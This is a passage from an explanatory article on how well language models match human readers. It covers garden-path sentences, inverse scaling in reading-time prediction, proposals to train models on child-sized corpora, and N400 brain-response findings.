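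Strong models also stayed closest to people on garden paths. With little reasoning before answering, GPT-5, released in 2025, correctly answered 93.7% of questions about the other structures but only 46.8% of those about garden paths. More reasoning raised its accuracy on garden paths by 29 to 55 percentage points, depending on the type. Amouyal and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the other structures mostly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while garden paths require a reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

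### Should a model share readers' limits?

*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that psycholinguists need models trained on roughly as much language as a person meets. One reason is inverse scaling, because a theory of reading that relies on a model's probabilities will look wrong if the model predicts words better than people do. Another reason is that a model trained on thousands of times more sentences than a child hears can't show what a child could learn. Its web text may even include linguistics textbooks that explain the constructions in the test.

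They recommend public training corpora that resemble children's experience, including sound and video, and a standard set of open models in several languages. They also see advantages outside psycholinguistics, since researchers can inspect and alter a small corpus, small research groups can afford to train on it, and methods that need little text would help with languages for which little text exists.

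The reading-time results support part of this case. The Pythia models predicted reading times best after 2 billion tokens of training and worse after 300 billion. But 2 billion is still far above the 100 million words that Wilcox and colleagues take as the human scale, and the models were still improving at that scale. The comparison is not exact, because models trained on child-sized corpora usually go through them many times. Oh and Linzen note that nobody yet knows whether such training removes the superhuman memory they describe. They also suggest other remedies, such as making a large model forget facts that most readers don't know, or returning to recurrent networks, which have to compress earlier text.

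Most people who build language models have no reason to want them to predict words the way human readers do. Wilcox and colleagues grant that scaling has largely benefited practical applications, and Oh and Linzen call superhuman prediction harmless or even desirable in many of them. Predicting "Tupelo" does a translation program no harm. The growing mismatch with human reading times in ordinary text also doesn't show that the models' grammar is getting worse, since the mismatch is greatest for rare words and names, where knowledge of the world helps prediction.

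It is also unclear whether larger models are becoming less like people in general. Michaelov and Levy point to research on the N400, an electrical response in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger for unexpected words. Models with more parameters and more training text predict this response better than smaller ones, but predict reading times worse.
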